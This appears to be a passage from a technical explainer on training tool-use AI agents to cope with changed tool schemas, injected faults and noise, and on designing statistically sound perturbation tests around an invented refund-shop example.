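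Liu and colleagues, who had presented the same tools in 32 ways, tested whether training on varied schemas helped Qwen3-4B. They wrote 2,000 training requests for eight of their twelve domains. They trained some copies of the model on the original schema alone and others on a rotation of seven schemas, including the original, the fully merged tool, transactions, reference resolution and schema discovery. They trained on each set by imitation and by GRPO, and averaged three runs. The table gives the untrained model's success rate and the change in points after training.

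| Schema in the test | Untrained (%) | Imitation, one schema | Imitation, seven | GRPO, one schema | GRPO, seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77 | +2 | −8 | +5 | +4 |
| Fully merged | 36 | +11 | +34 | +11 | +43 |
| Transaction | 28 | −10 | +23 | +2 | +34 |
| Schema discovery | 7 | −5 | +67 | +6 | +68 |
| Reference resolution | 77 | −13 | −4 | +6 | +11 |
| One merged tool per class | 66 | −26 | 0 | +5 | +5 |
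| No descriptions | 78 | 0 | −10 | +4 | +3 |

Training with GRPO on seven schemas cut the drop from 41 points to 2 with the merged tool, from 70 to 6 with schema discovery, and from 49 to 19 with transactions. Training with GRPO on the original schema alone left all three drops large, so general practice with tools was not enough.

Imitating the mixture repaired performance on the same schemas but worsened it on others, including the original. Some of that harm comes from how the training was done. Success on the original schema ranged from 42% to 84% across four runs. The training requests also followed fixed templates, whereas the test requests were chatty. Variety in wording mattered more than the number of recordings in a separate experiment, where 500 recordings with chatty requests gave an average success rate of 68.0% over ten variants and 4,000 with templated requests gave 60.7%.

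In GRPO runs with an earlier mixture of six schemas, success with schema discovery reached 75% without a KL penalty but only 25% with a small one. The penalty probably preserved the untrained model's habit of guessing argument names.

### Mixing altered runs with ordinary ones

Lv and colleagues vary the recordings used for imitation, which otherwise show no errors or refusals. Their remedy, Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning, replaces a share α of the data with edited recordings:

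D = (1 − α) D_clean ∪ α · G(D_clean),

where D_clean is the set of ordinary recordings and G is the program that edits them. The default α is 0.3. In the refund shop, the three kinds of edit might look like this:

- A feedback edit inserts an unexpected result and a suitable response. The call to refund_order returns a notice that issue_credit has replaced it, and the recording continues with a call to issue_credit.
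- A solvability edit inserts a fatal error when no other tool can do the job, and the recording ends with a refusal.
- A symbolic edit rewords the names and descriptions of tools, or adds meaningless characters to them.

The next table shows results on the hardest tests after 800 training steps. The first three columns of figures are drops in points, and the last is the share of impossible tasks that the agent correctly refused.

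| Training recordings | Misleading names | Redirection to another tool | Reversed order of lookups | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 50.4 | 45.3 | 28.0 | 0.2% |
| All three kinds of edit | 4.1 | 5.3 | 9.8 | 99.6% |
| Feedback edits only | 30.1 | 3.2 | 27.0 | 1.7% |
| Solvability edits only | 38.9 | 36.5 | 31.7 | 99.2% |
| Symbolic edits only | 14.9 | 34.2 | 10.6 | 2.1% |

Each kind of edit mainly fixes the weakness it targets. Practice at recovering from errors taught the agent almost nothing about when to refuse, and refusal training did little to improve its recovery. Raising α to 0.4 or lowering it to 0.2 gave slightly worse results on every test.

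The size of these drops is uncertain. They differ from those in the main experiment, where reversing the lookups lowered the imitation agent's score by 43 points. After only 200 steps, the agent trained on edited recordings also appears to gain 28.6 points from misleading names. That makes little sense if the baseline is its own original score, so the baseline may be the ordinary agent's score at the same stage. The differences between the rows are large enough to matter whichever baseline was used.

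Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, do something similar for verifier training. Their method, NoisyAgent, makes some users ambiguous, inconsistent or long-winded, and makes some tool calls fail or return truncated, misleading or redundant results. The model makes 64 attempts at each task, at most half of them noisy.

The method compares each attempt only with others made under the same condition, noisy or clean. Suppose three of four clean attempts at a refund pass, but only one of four noisy attempts does. Half of the eight attempts pass, so if GRPO pooled them, every success would get an advantage of +1. With separate groups, each clean success gets +0.58 and the noisy success gets +1.73, so the update gives the noisy success three times as much weight as each clean one.

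Training starts without noise. Whenever the gap between clean and noisy success falls below 5 points, the software makes the noise more severe and applies it to more attempts. The table averages results over six customer-service, delivery and travel domains, with drops calculated before rounding. The ordinary training uses GSPO, a relative of GRPO, and NoisyAgent builds on GSPO.

| Model | Training | Clean test (%) | Noisy test (%) | Drop |
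|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 19.3 | 14.9 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 28.6 | 22.1 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | NoisyAgent | 29.9 | 25.9 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 28.7 | 21.5 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | Ordinary | 35.9 | 27.5 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | NoisyAgent | 37.7 | 32.1 | 5.6 |

NoisyAgent removes a little over a third of the performance drop that remains after ordinary training, and it also slightly improves performance without noise. Clean attempts are essential to the training. When Chen and colleagues made every attempt noisy, the 8B model's success rate in the clean delivery domain was 14.75%, barely above the untrained model's 13.75% and well below the full method's 22.25%. Skipping the gradual increase in difficulty lowered performance by less than 2 points.

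### Noise inside the model

Some research on robust agents disturbs the model instead of its environment. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, add random noise to the intermediate values that the model computes in its feed-forward layers, which hold a large share of its parameters. During reinforcement learning, their method, SPrPO, replaces each such value h with

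(1 + ξ)h, where ξ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.

SPrPO adds weaker noise to the parts of the model where noise would most disrupt learning. The method is meant to produce an agent that still works after a developer compresses it to save computing costs. After the researchers stored the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model at 6-bit precision, its WebShop success rate was 55.7% with SPrPO and 45.2% with ordinary training. After they removed 20% of the feed-forward channels, the rates were 12.4% and 2.3%.

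WebShop stayed the same in these tests, with the same two actions under the same names. An agent could pass all of them and still write "click" after a developer renames the action to "press". SPrPO might also make agents less brittle to changes like this, but these experiments don't test it.

### Changes left out of training

In most of the experiments so far, the test changes resemble the training changes. One of the feedback edits, a notice that redirects the agent to another tool, is also one of the tests. The solvability edits likewise match the test with a fatal error, although Lv and colleagues generated their edits without using the test's variations. NoisyAgent's main test, AgentNoiseBench, also combines user noise with tool noise, and several of the same researchers built it. Its tasks are new to the agent, but the main results don't include a type of noise deliberately kept out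 of training.

Liu and colleagues kept some kinds of change out of training so they could test on them. They trained Qwen3-4B by imitation on seven changes: full merging, cutting one tool's numerical range in two, splitting a tool by one of its options, nested arguments, meaningless names, transactions and reference resolution. The gains over the untrained model shrank as the test changes became less familiar.

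| Changes in the test | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The seven trained changes | 14.6 |
| A numerical range cut at four points instead of one | 11.2 |
| New combinations of trained changes | 8.8 |
| Splitting by every option, or merging small groups of related tools | −2.4 |
| One merged tool per class, or schema discovery | 1.2 |

The researchers conclude that training repairs a variant only if the variant appears in the training data. The last two rows are weaker evidence for this than they look. Splitting tools hardly hurt Qwen3-4B before training, so there was little to repair. Schema discovery could improve much more, since the untrained model scored 7%, but the table averages it with merging by class. Imitation on the original schema had cut the score for merging by class by 26 points, so a similar loss here could offset a real gain on schema discovery.

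Some of the study's other runs contradict the conclusion. Training an agent to imitate only recordings of transactions raised its success with the fully merged tool from 37% to 75%, slightly more than training it on a mixture that contained the merged tool. It also raised success with schema discovery from 7% to 35%. Transactions, merged tools and schema discovery look different, but in all three an agent does worse if it writes the call it expects instead of the one the schema requires. Training on one of them may weaken that habit in general.

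GRPO on transactions alone gave less consistent results. Success with schema discovery reached 49% in one run with a small KL penalty, but averaged 20% over two runs without the penalty. Success also depended on how the harness handled invalid calls. If the harness rejected them, with or without an explanation, the agent reached 49%. If the harness repaired the calls and ran them, the agent reached only 8%. Repairing malformed calls without telling the agent may therefore remove the training signal for reading the schema. But most of these figures come from single runs.

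Training on the edited recordings also helped with a change unlike any of the edits. Symbolic edits change only names and descriptions, but on their own they cut the drop in the reversed-lookup test from 28.0 points to 10.6. This is probably because an agent trained on many versions of the documentation has to read it, and the documentation also gives the new order.

Training on renamed tools has limits, though. When Tajdini and colleagues swapped two action names, the AgentLM-7B model failed. It had learned that an action can have several names, but not that a familiar name can change meaning.

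### New tools and new environments

Gains from varied training partly carry over to new tools presented in a familiar way. In the four domains that Liu and colleagues kept out of training, the GRPO agent retained 65% of its gain on transactions and 71% of its gain on schema discovery. The imitation agent retained 43% and 67%.

The gains were much smaller on existing benchmarks whose tools had been rewritten in the same ways. GRPO on the mixture raised scores by an average of 3 points on the kinds of variant used in training and 0.3 points on the others. A few gains were large, such as 21 points with merged tools in the retail tasks of τ²-bench. On BFCL, however, merging had reduced the untrained model's score from 33% to 0, and training recovered only 1 point, even though it had included merged tools. On the original versions of the benchmarks, the trained model gained 12 and 8 points in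 the two τ²-bench domains, where it also played the customer, and lost 1 to 10 points on the other three benchmarks.

Training in one environment can also damage performance in others. *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, by Liu and colleagues at Meta, links the damage to how much information each observation contains, measured in characters, and how much planning a task needs, measured by the average length of a run. Training in ALFWorld, where observations average 1,572 characters, did the most damage. Training in Sokoban and SciWorld, where observations average about 3,000 characters and runs were longest, did the least. However, the character count depends partly on how observations are presented, and Liu and colleagues had rewritten Sokoban's grid as a list of coordinates.

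The paper then tested the first idea by adding irrelevant text to the observations in half of the training runs. A household task might mention that the wall is blue, or describe a monitor showing a shopping page. Agents were trained from two starting checkpoints in three environments and tested in the others, which makes fifteen comparisons. In the new environments, agents trained without the extra text scored an average of 6.8 points below their starting checkpoint, compared with 4.0 points below for agents trained with it. The method prevented some of the harm, but only one of the fifteen scores was higher than before training. The paper reports relative improvements of up to 42.5%, though its scores and formula give 29.6% for that case.

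Written reasoning sometimes made a larger difference. After training in ALFWorld, one agent scored 30.5% in WebShop if it reasoned before acting and 1.0% if it didn't. The agent without reasoning still improved by 51 points in ALFWorld, so its training score gave little sign that it would do badly in WebShop. Reasoning didn't always help. Agents trained in WebShop, for example, did better at Sokoban without it.

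### Thousands of generated tools

Developers can now generate far more variety than seven schemas or four environments. Apple's *SynthAPI* system uses a language model to write whole applications, including their databases, tools, tasks and verifiers. Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, used it to create 64 applications with 10,472 tools and 458,752 tasks. They trained 849 models on different selections from this collection, by imitating successful runs of GLM-5.2.

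With only 64 to 512 tasks, agents did best when all the tasks came from eight applications. From 4,096 tasks onward, they did best with all 64 applications. The researchers summarise the results in a formula for an agent's score on new applications, where 0 is the untrained model's score and 1 is the best score that any trained model reached:

score = σ(c₀ + c₁ log₂(A·S·D)) × σ(b₀ + b₁ log₂ T)^ν.

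Here A is the number of applications, S is the number of different databases per task, D is the amount of irrelevant data in each database, and T is the number of tasks written for each application. The function σ rises from 0 to 1, and the other letters are constants fitted for each model size. The first factor sets a ceiling that rises with variety, and the second describes how close an agent gets to that ceiling as T grows.

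Two ways of building 32,768 tasks for the model with 9 billion parameters give different scores. One uses 32 applications with 1,024 tasks each, one database per task and D = 2. The first factor, which is the ceiling, is about 0.76 and the second is 0.98, for a score of 0.75. The other uses 64 applications with 128 tasks each, four databases per task and D = 4. Having fewer tasks per application lowers the second factor to 0.94, but the ceiling rises to 0.89, for a score of 0.83.

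Training on the more varied set raised the success rate on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks across several apps, from 53.0% to 56.2%. The gain was 6.6 points for a smaller model and 0.3 for a larger one. The formula can't show how much of the gain comes from a greater variety of tools, because doubling the applications, the databases or the irrelevant data has the same effect on its result.

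A model trained on the full collection reached 77.0% on AppWorld, up from 26.4% before training. This is good evidence that an agent can learn to use tools it has never seen. But Szot and colleagues used the same interface in training and in every test. The agent always writes Python code, finds tools with the same three lookup functions and receives the same prompt. The format is also modelled on AppWorld's, which may help explain why the model gained about 51 points there but only 5 on another benchmark, ASTRA-Bench. BFCL's multi-turn tasks include some with missing functions or parameters, but its overall score combines them with ordinary tasks.

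Other teams use generated environments for reinforcement learning. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes 1,000 environments with 35,062 tools and reports that agents trained in them also work in unseen environments. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports better results from far fewer environments. In a comparison by Szot and colleagues, Qwen3-4B scored 33.5% on BFCL without extra training, 40.8% after training with Agent World Model and 48.5% with EnvFactory. The number of environments is therefore not the only factor, but the training methods differed too much to identify the others. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 560-billion-parameter model trained in many generated environments with gradually increasing noise, an approach similar to NoisyAgent's but on a larger scale.

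These projects support their claims mainly with scores on other benchmarks, which have new tools, new tasks and often a new way of presenting both. A higher score there shows that the training was useful, but not whether the agent can handle a kind of change that its training left out.

### A general skill or a longer list

Varied training might teach agents a general skill, such as reading the current schema and responding to what tools return, or it might only add to the cases they recognise. The small gains on rewritten benchmarks and AgentLM's failure when two names were swapped suggest that it only adds cases. But that can't easily explain why training on transactions helped with merged tools, or why rewording descriptions helped agents follow a new order.

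The evidence best fits the view that agents learn habits that work for several changes, such as copying a name from the schema or trying another tool after an error. They handle a new change easily if those habits are enough. Refusing an impossible task needs a different habit, which the agents didn't learn until their training included refusals.

Training on more varied environments might still produce a broader skill, as it did in the CoinRun platform game once agents trained on 16,000 levels. The tool-use studies used either a few interface changes or thousands of tools behind one interface. An experiment could train separate agents on two, ten and fifty kinds of interface change, then test them all on the same kinds left out of training. This would show whether performance on unfamiliar changes keeps improving with variety.

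## How to build a test that changes the environment

An experiment like that needs a test in which a lower score comes from the changed environment and not from luck, extra difficulty or a weak verifier. The invented refund shop can serve as the example again. A customer reports a broken kettle on order 4417, and the agent should refund €38.

### Fix the task and the verifier

The experimenter first writes down everything that will stay the same: the customer's request, the starting database, the model and its settings, the harness, and the limits on turns and tool calls. The verifier again requires a refund of €38 on order 4417 and no other changes to the database. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) also checks final states, for example that a flight reservation is confirmed and in the right passenger's name.

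The result will hold only for the configuration the shop tested. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and evidence from the exact system in use. If the shop later changes the prompt, the model or a tool, it has to retest whatever the change affects.

### Define the changes in advance

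"Robust to new tools" means little until someone specifies which new tools. For the shop, the experimenter might choose five changes:

- **Rename:** refund_order becomes issue_credit.
- **Nest:** the order number and amount move inside a "details" object.
- **Reorder:** the schema lists the amount before the order number.
- **Reformat:** find_order returns a table instead of JSON.
- **Merge:** the three tools become one tool, "shop", with an operation field.

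Each variant run uses one of the five, chosen at random with equal probability. The average drop depends on these probabilities as well as the agent, so the report should include them. A developer could instead base the probabilities on past updates, such as the Notion and Stripe changes that Chattopadhyay and colleagues examined.

Mahmud and colleagues describe several alternatives to their code-rewriting generator that can help locate the cause of a drop in performance, though they haven't run them. One applies a single kind of rewrite at a time. Another rewrites only the surrounding code and leaves the files the agent must edit untouched. If the agent still did worse, the cause would be the surrounding code, not difficulty in finding or reading the code that needs fixing.

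Tests that add timeouts or other faults belong in a separate group because they require actions the original task didn't. Tasks that a fault makes impossible belong in a third group, where the agent should refuse.

### Replay a reference solution

The reference solution looks up order 4417, refunds €38 and sends a message. For the merged variant, the experimenter rewrites the second step as a call to "shop" with refund_order in the operation field, runs the whole sequence and checks the result with the verifier. If the run fails, the variant is broken. The experimenter should also replay two wrong solutions, one that does nothing and one that refunds €83, because the verifier is broken if either passes.

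A successful replay proves that a solution exists, but the agent may still lack the information to find it. When Liu and colleagues had a language model reword their requests, they also checked that the new wording still contained the values needed for the reference calls. For 49 of the 2,748 requests, too many values were missing or unclear, so they kept the original wording. *AgentPerturb* relies on a language model's judgement for this kind of check.

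Faults have to occur at the same point each time, or you can't use the replay to draw conclusions about the agent's run. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) stores a fault plan with every task. A fault can be set to occur on a particular tool, on its nth call, on certain arguments, or at random from a fixed seed. In the shop, find_order might time out on its first call and work on its second, so the reference solution needs one retry.

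The software that translates calls between the two schemas can itself cause failures. Liu and colleagues found that the conversation history has to show the agent's calls as the agent wrote them. If the software put the translated calls there instead, the model copied the old tool names on its next turn, and those calls were rejected. An experimenter who overlooked this would wrongly conclude that the agent had failed to adapt to the new names.

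### Run the original and the variant in pairs

The agent should attempt the same requests in the original shop and in the variants. Some requests are hard in either version, and subtracting the two scores for each request removes much of this variation in difficulty. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), this pairing cuts the variance of the difference by a third when the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5 and there is no noise between runs.

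It also helps to compare two batches of runs in the original shop. If they differ by 4 points, a 4-point drop in a variant is weak evidence that the change hurt the agent's performance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind, on two samples from the same model.

With a limited number of runs, the experimenter has to choose between trying more variants and repeating each one. Mahmud and colleagues work out the answer for a single task. If the agent attempts N random variants K times each, for R = NK runs in total, the variance of its average score is

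σ²/N + ν/R,

where σ² measures how much the success rate differs between variants and ν is the average noise between runs on the same variant. Repeating a variant uses up runs without increasing N, so the best estimate comes from a fresh variant for every run. Suppose the agent always succeeds on 80% of variants and always fails on the rest. Twenty variants with one run each give a standard error of 9 points, while four variants with five runs each give 20 points.

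This applies only to estimating the average. Finding out which change does the most harm requires having the agent attempt many requests under each change.

### Keep some kinds of change out of training

If the developer also trains on variants, some kinds of change should appear only in the test. The shop could train its agent on renamed, nested and reordered tools, then test it on those and on the reformatted and merged ones. Holding back one synonym for refund_order would be much less informative, because the agent would have practised with other synonyms. Liu and colleagues found that training helped little with most kinds of change it had left out.

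The changes held back for testing should be ones that hurt the agent's performance before training, since otherwise it has little room to improve. The developer also shouldn't use them to decide when to stop training, because choosing the checkpoint that does best on a change, such as merged tools, is a mild form of training on it.

### Score every run with two verifiers

Two verifiers, one ordinary and one strict, can help to tell a brittle agent from one that never did the task properly. In the shop, the ordinary verifier might check only that order 4417 has a refund, while the strict one also checks the amount and the rest of the database. Both can grade the same runs.

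| Original shop: ordinary, strict | Variant: ordinary, strict | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Pass, pass | Pass, pass | The agent does the task in both |
| Pass, pass | Fail, fail | The change stopped an agent that could do the task |
| Pass, pass | Pass, fail | The change led to an error that the ordinary verifier accepts |
| Pass, fail | Pass, fail | The agent never did the task, and the change made no difference |
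| Pass, fail | Fail, fail | The agent never did the task, and the change exposed this |

A single run can follow any of these patterns by luck, so it's best to compare success rates. Suppose the ordinary verifier passes 90% of runs in the original shop and 70% in the variants, a drop of 20 points. If the strict verifier passes 60% in the original and 55% in the variants, the real drop is only 5 points, and the other 15 come from a fall in false passes. If the strict verifier's rates are instead 88% and 58%, the real drop is 30 points, and the ordinary verifier's results understate it by a third.

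The strict verifier also has to accept correct solutions that differ from the reference, such as one that sends the message before issuing the refund. If a run passes the strict verifier but fails the ordinary one, the ordinary one is rejecting correct work. Some SWE-bench tests did this by requiring names that weren't in the task description.

### Subtract the drop before training

Even with a strict verifier, a drop may only mean that the variant is harder. Testing the same model before and after training gives an estimate of how much of the drop is due to training:

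drop associated with training = drop after training − drop before training.

Gu and colleagues renamed the actions in ALFWorld and tested Qwen3-14B before and after imitation training. Before training, it scored 50.5 with the original names, 49 with synonyms and 45 with symbols. The two renamed versions average 47, a drop of 3.5 points. After training, the scores were 55, 44 and 36, a drop of 15 points, which is 11.5 more than before training. The table adds the other three models from the same experiment.

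| Model | Drop before | Drop after | Difference | Change in original score | Change in average variant score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 3.5 | 15 | 11.5 | +4.5 | −7 |
| Qwen3-8B | −3.5 | 14 | 17.5 | +5 | −12.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.5 | 23 | 21.5 | +23 | +1.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −3.5 | 23.75 | 27.25 | +23.5 | −3.75 |

The last two columns matter because a large difference can arise in two ways. Qwen3-8B became much worse with new names, whereas Gemma 3 4B improved a lot with the old names and hardly at all with the new ones.

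The result for Qwen3-14B is uncertain on its own. The scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests 200 tasks. With 200 tasks, and treating the scores as independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 12 points. It is better evidence that all four models changed in the same direction.

The subtraction also assumes that the change makes the task equally hard for the model before and after training. Gemma 3 4B started at 7.5, so its score couldn't fall far. The result also doesn't show which part of the training caused the drop. To find out, the developer could train a second copy on the same runs with varied action names and compare the two.

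### How many runs the test needs

Small drops take far more runs to detect than large ones. For independent runs, a standard approximation for the number needed in each condition is

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²,

where p is the success rate in the original environment and q is the rate in the variant. The factor 7.85 corresponds to a 5% two-sided test with 80% power. Such a test has a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one of the given size. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, provides software for calculations of this kind.

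| Fall in success rate | Runs needed in each condition |
|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | 79 |
| 80% to 70% | about 290 |
| 80% to 75% | about 1,090 |
| 80% to 78% | about 6,500 |

The last row is close to the average loss that Mahmud and colleagues found in rewritten repositories. They had 8,640 runs in each condition across all their agents, but only 520 or 560 for each combination of model, harness and benchmark. Pairing helps, but unsurprisingly, most of the individual results were not statistically significant.

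Many published comparisons run each task only once, which is not enough to detect differences of this size. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analysed 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that an agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run the researchers counted. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis which estimates that detecting a 2-point gain on the benchmark's 500 tasks takes about 9 runs per task, and a 1-point gain about 36. On four other tasks, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) attributes 53.9% of the variation in scores to repeated runs of the same configuration, which is more than it attributes to all the differences between configurations.

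### Repeated runs are not new tasks

The shop could reach 1,090 runs by having the agent attempt ten requests 109 times each, but these runs wouldn't be 1,090 independent samples of what customers ask. Suppose the new tool name makes the agent fail only on partial refunds, which 5% of customers want. If the agent otherwise always succeeds, the true drop is 5 points. Ten randomly chosen requests have a 60% chance of including no partial refund, and the measured drop is then zero. If they include one, the measured drop is 10 points. Repeating the same ten requests makes either wrong result look more certain.

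Miller's formula for paired tests separates the two sources of uncertainty:

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ².

Here n is the number of tasks, K is the number of runs per task in each environment, and δ is the smallest drop the test should detect. The noise between runs is σ_A² in the original environment and σ_B² in the variant, and ω² measures how much the true drop varies between tasks. Running each task more times reduces the noise terms but not ω².

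In Miller's example, σ_A² and σ_B² are both 1/6, ω² is 1/9 and there are 198 tasks. The smallest detectable difference is 13.2 points with one run per task and 7.5 with ten. By the same formula, the difference would stay above 6.6 points even with unlimited runs. Detecting a 5-point drop would take at least 349 tasks.

The analysis therefore has to treat each task as a unit, including any paraphrases of its request. The simplest way is to average all the runs of a task in each environment, subtract one average from the other, and calculate the standard error from these differences, one per task. Chandrahas's software can also resample whole groups of related results. Miller gives an example from MGSM, a benchmark of 250 school mathematics questions in ten languages. Counting all 2,500 versions as independent gives a standard error of 0.86 points, but grouping the translations of each question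 gives 1.62.

A small pilot can show whether to add tasks or repetitions. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between tasks rather than between repeated runs. Here, the experimenter should calculate it for the drops in score after the environment changes. A high value means that adding tasks will help more than repeating the existing ones.

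Repetition is enough if the experimenter cares only about a fixed set of tasks. Mahmud and colleagues state that they made this choice, and their intervals apply to the 54 issues they tested, not to all the issues in the two benchmarks.

### What to report

Suppose the agent completes 80% of 200 requests in the original shop. In the variants, it completes 79% with the renamed tool, 79% with nested arguments, 80% with reordered ones, 77% with the reformatted output and 45% with the merged tool. A useful report would include:

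| Measure | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Mean drop | 8 points, from 80% to 72%, with a 95% interval |
| Relative drop | 10% of the original successes |
| Worst variant | Merged tool, a drop of 35 points |
| Spread over tasks | 20 of the 200 requests account for half of the loss |
| Cost | 15% more tokens per successful run |
| Unsolvable tasks | 30 correct refusals in 50 |

The most important result here is that four of the changes did almost no harm and one was severe, which the mean drop doesn't show. The mean also depends on the chosen distribution of variants. If half of the variant runs had used the merged tool, the same agent's mean drop would have been about 18 points. The relative drop makes it easier to compare agents with different original scores.

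The worst of many variants will look bad partly by chance. In a test of 31 harmless rewrites, one or two would show a significant effect at the 5% level by chance alone. To account for this, Holm's correction, which Chandrahas's software includes, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one less than that number, and so on. A simpler safeguard is to rerun the worst variant on new requests and report the second result.

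A test should also report results separately for each type of fault. Sigdel and Baral tested three simple rule-based agents on 1,000 tasks, and all three completed 25%. That figure is an average of about 50% on tasks with timeouts or changed schemas and zero on tasks with rate limits or permission failures. Sigdel and Baral also report the share of tasks an agent completes with at most k tool calls, for several values of k. An agent that needs forty retries to get the refund right would do badly on this measure.

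For the unsolvable tasks, the shop could make refund_order fail permanently and provide no replacement tool. The agent should then tell the customer that it can't issue the refund and pass the case to a person. Pan and colleagues count this as reliable behaviour if the agent recognises that it can't support a conclusion. The test report should also state how many solvable requests the agent refused, because an agent that refuses every request would get a perfect score on the unsolvable tasks.

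### Repetition, rewording and faults together

These measures test one kind of problem at a time, but a real agent may face a badly worded request and a slow server in the same run. *ReliabilityBench* combines them in what Gupta calls a reliability surface, R(k, ε, λ). This is the probability that an agent completes a task in all of k attempts, averaged over the tasks, when the rewording has strength ε and faults occur at level λ.

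The benchmark uses ε to control changes to the request and λ to control tool faults. At ε = 0.1, it swaps in synonyms, changes date formats and reorders requirements. At ε = 0.2, it adds irrelevant details, paraphrases and corrections in the middle of the request. At λ = 0.2, roughly 15% to 20% of tool calls meet a fault, such as a timeout or an incomplete response.

A test can separate agents with the same average score by running each task k times and counting it as passed only if every attempt succeeds. With k = 8, an agent with a 90% chance of success on every attempt would pass about 43% of the tasks. An agent that always completes 90% of the tasks and always fails the rest would still score 90%.

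Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, each in two harnesses, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% without rewording to 88.1% at ε = 0.2. Each figure covers 160 runs, so the drop is 14 runs. Each task was run eight times at each level, so failures on just two tasks could account for the whole drop. The evidence for ranking the faults is even weaker. Rate limits appear to be the most harmful, with 93.75% success compared with 96.25% for a mixture of faults, but the difference is two runs out of 80.

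*Beyond pass@1* (2026) also points out that *ReliabilityBench* covers only two models and short tasks. Gupta suggests that an agent with a benchmark score of 90% will achieve 70% to 80% in production. The experiments can't support that estimate, because Gupta chose the fault rates instead of measuring them in a working system. The design is more useful than the numbers, because a shop could use the same grid with its own requests and the error rates from its own logs.

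### Finding the hard variants cheaply

Testing every variant on every task takes many runs. Liu and colleagues needed almost 88,000 runs per model to test 32 schemas on 2,748 requests. They therefore checked how well smaller tests could rank the schemas from easiest to hardest for a given model. They compared each ranking with the full test's ranking using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

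| Test for each schema | Correlation with the full ranking |
|---|---|
| Likelihood that the model assigns to the correct calls | 0.52 |
| 36 simple instructions written from the schema | 0.57 |
| 36 real requests | 0.72 |
| 100 real requests | 0.81 |
| 800 real requests | 0.92 |

About 100 requests per schema gave nearly the same ranking as the full set, at under 4% of the cost. The simple instructions did worse than the same number of real requests, partly because a model can follow a protocol in isolation but stop following it during a task. On existing benchmarks, 36 tasks reached an average of 0.82, counting only the cases in which the full ranking was itself stable.

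A test can rank the variants well without measuring the drop accurately. With 100 requests, a success rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The shop could use 100 requests per variant to find the few that look worst, then test those on a larger, fresh set. After any further training, it should draw a new sample instead of relying on the quick tests. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on several schemas, the likelihood test's correlation went from moderately positive to negative.

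### Public variants and deliberate attacks

Once an experimenter publishes a set of variants, developers can train on them, and an agent may then score well only because it has seen them before. The experimenter can reduce this risk by publishing the program that generates the variants and drawing new ones for each test. Mahmud and colleagues work this way. They don't fix a random seed, and they expect anyone who repeats the study to draw 20 fresh variants per issue and find similar effects.

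Even if the generator draws new changes for each test, a developer can train on its output, and the agent will then have practised every kind of change it makes. This training is legitimate, since an agent that has learned to handle renamed tools is more useful to the shop. But the agent's score no longer predicts how it will cope with other kinds of change, so the experimenter needs to keep a few kinds private. The experimenter also needs to replace the tasks, because a model that has memorised the fix for a public issue may still recall it after someone rewrites the surrounding code.

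Random variants understate what a deliberate attacker could do. If an agent fails on only one variant in 100, its average score drops by only 1 percentage point, but an attacker who finds that variant can make it fail every time. Even if the agent passes 300 random variants without a failure, the test shows only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of the variants in the distribution they were drawn from break the agent.

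A shop that writes its own tools mainly needs the agent's average result across variants, because its programmers aren't choosing names to confuse the agent. If outsiders can supply tools or edit their descriptions, the shop should also run a search, using a program that chooses each new variant based on the agent's earlier failures. Every variant still has to pass the replay check, and the worst one should be rerun to rule out bad luck. The report should state how many variants the search tried, since a longer or better search might find a worse one.
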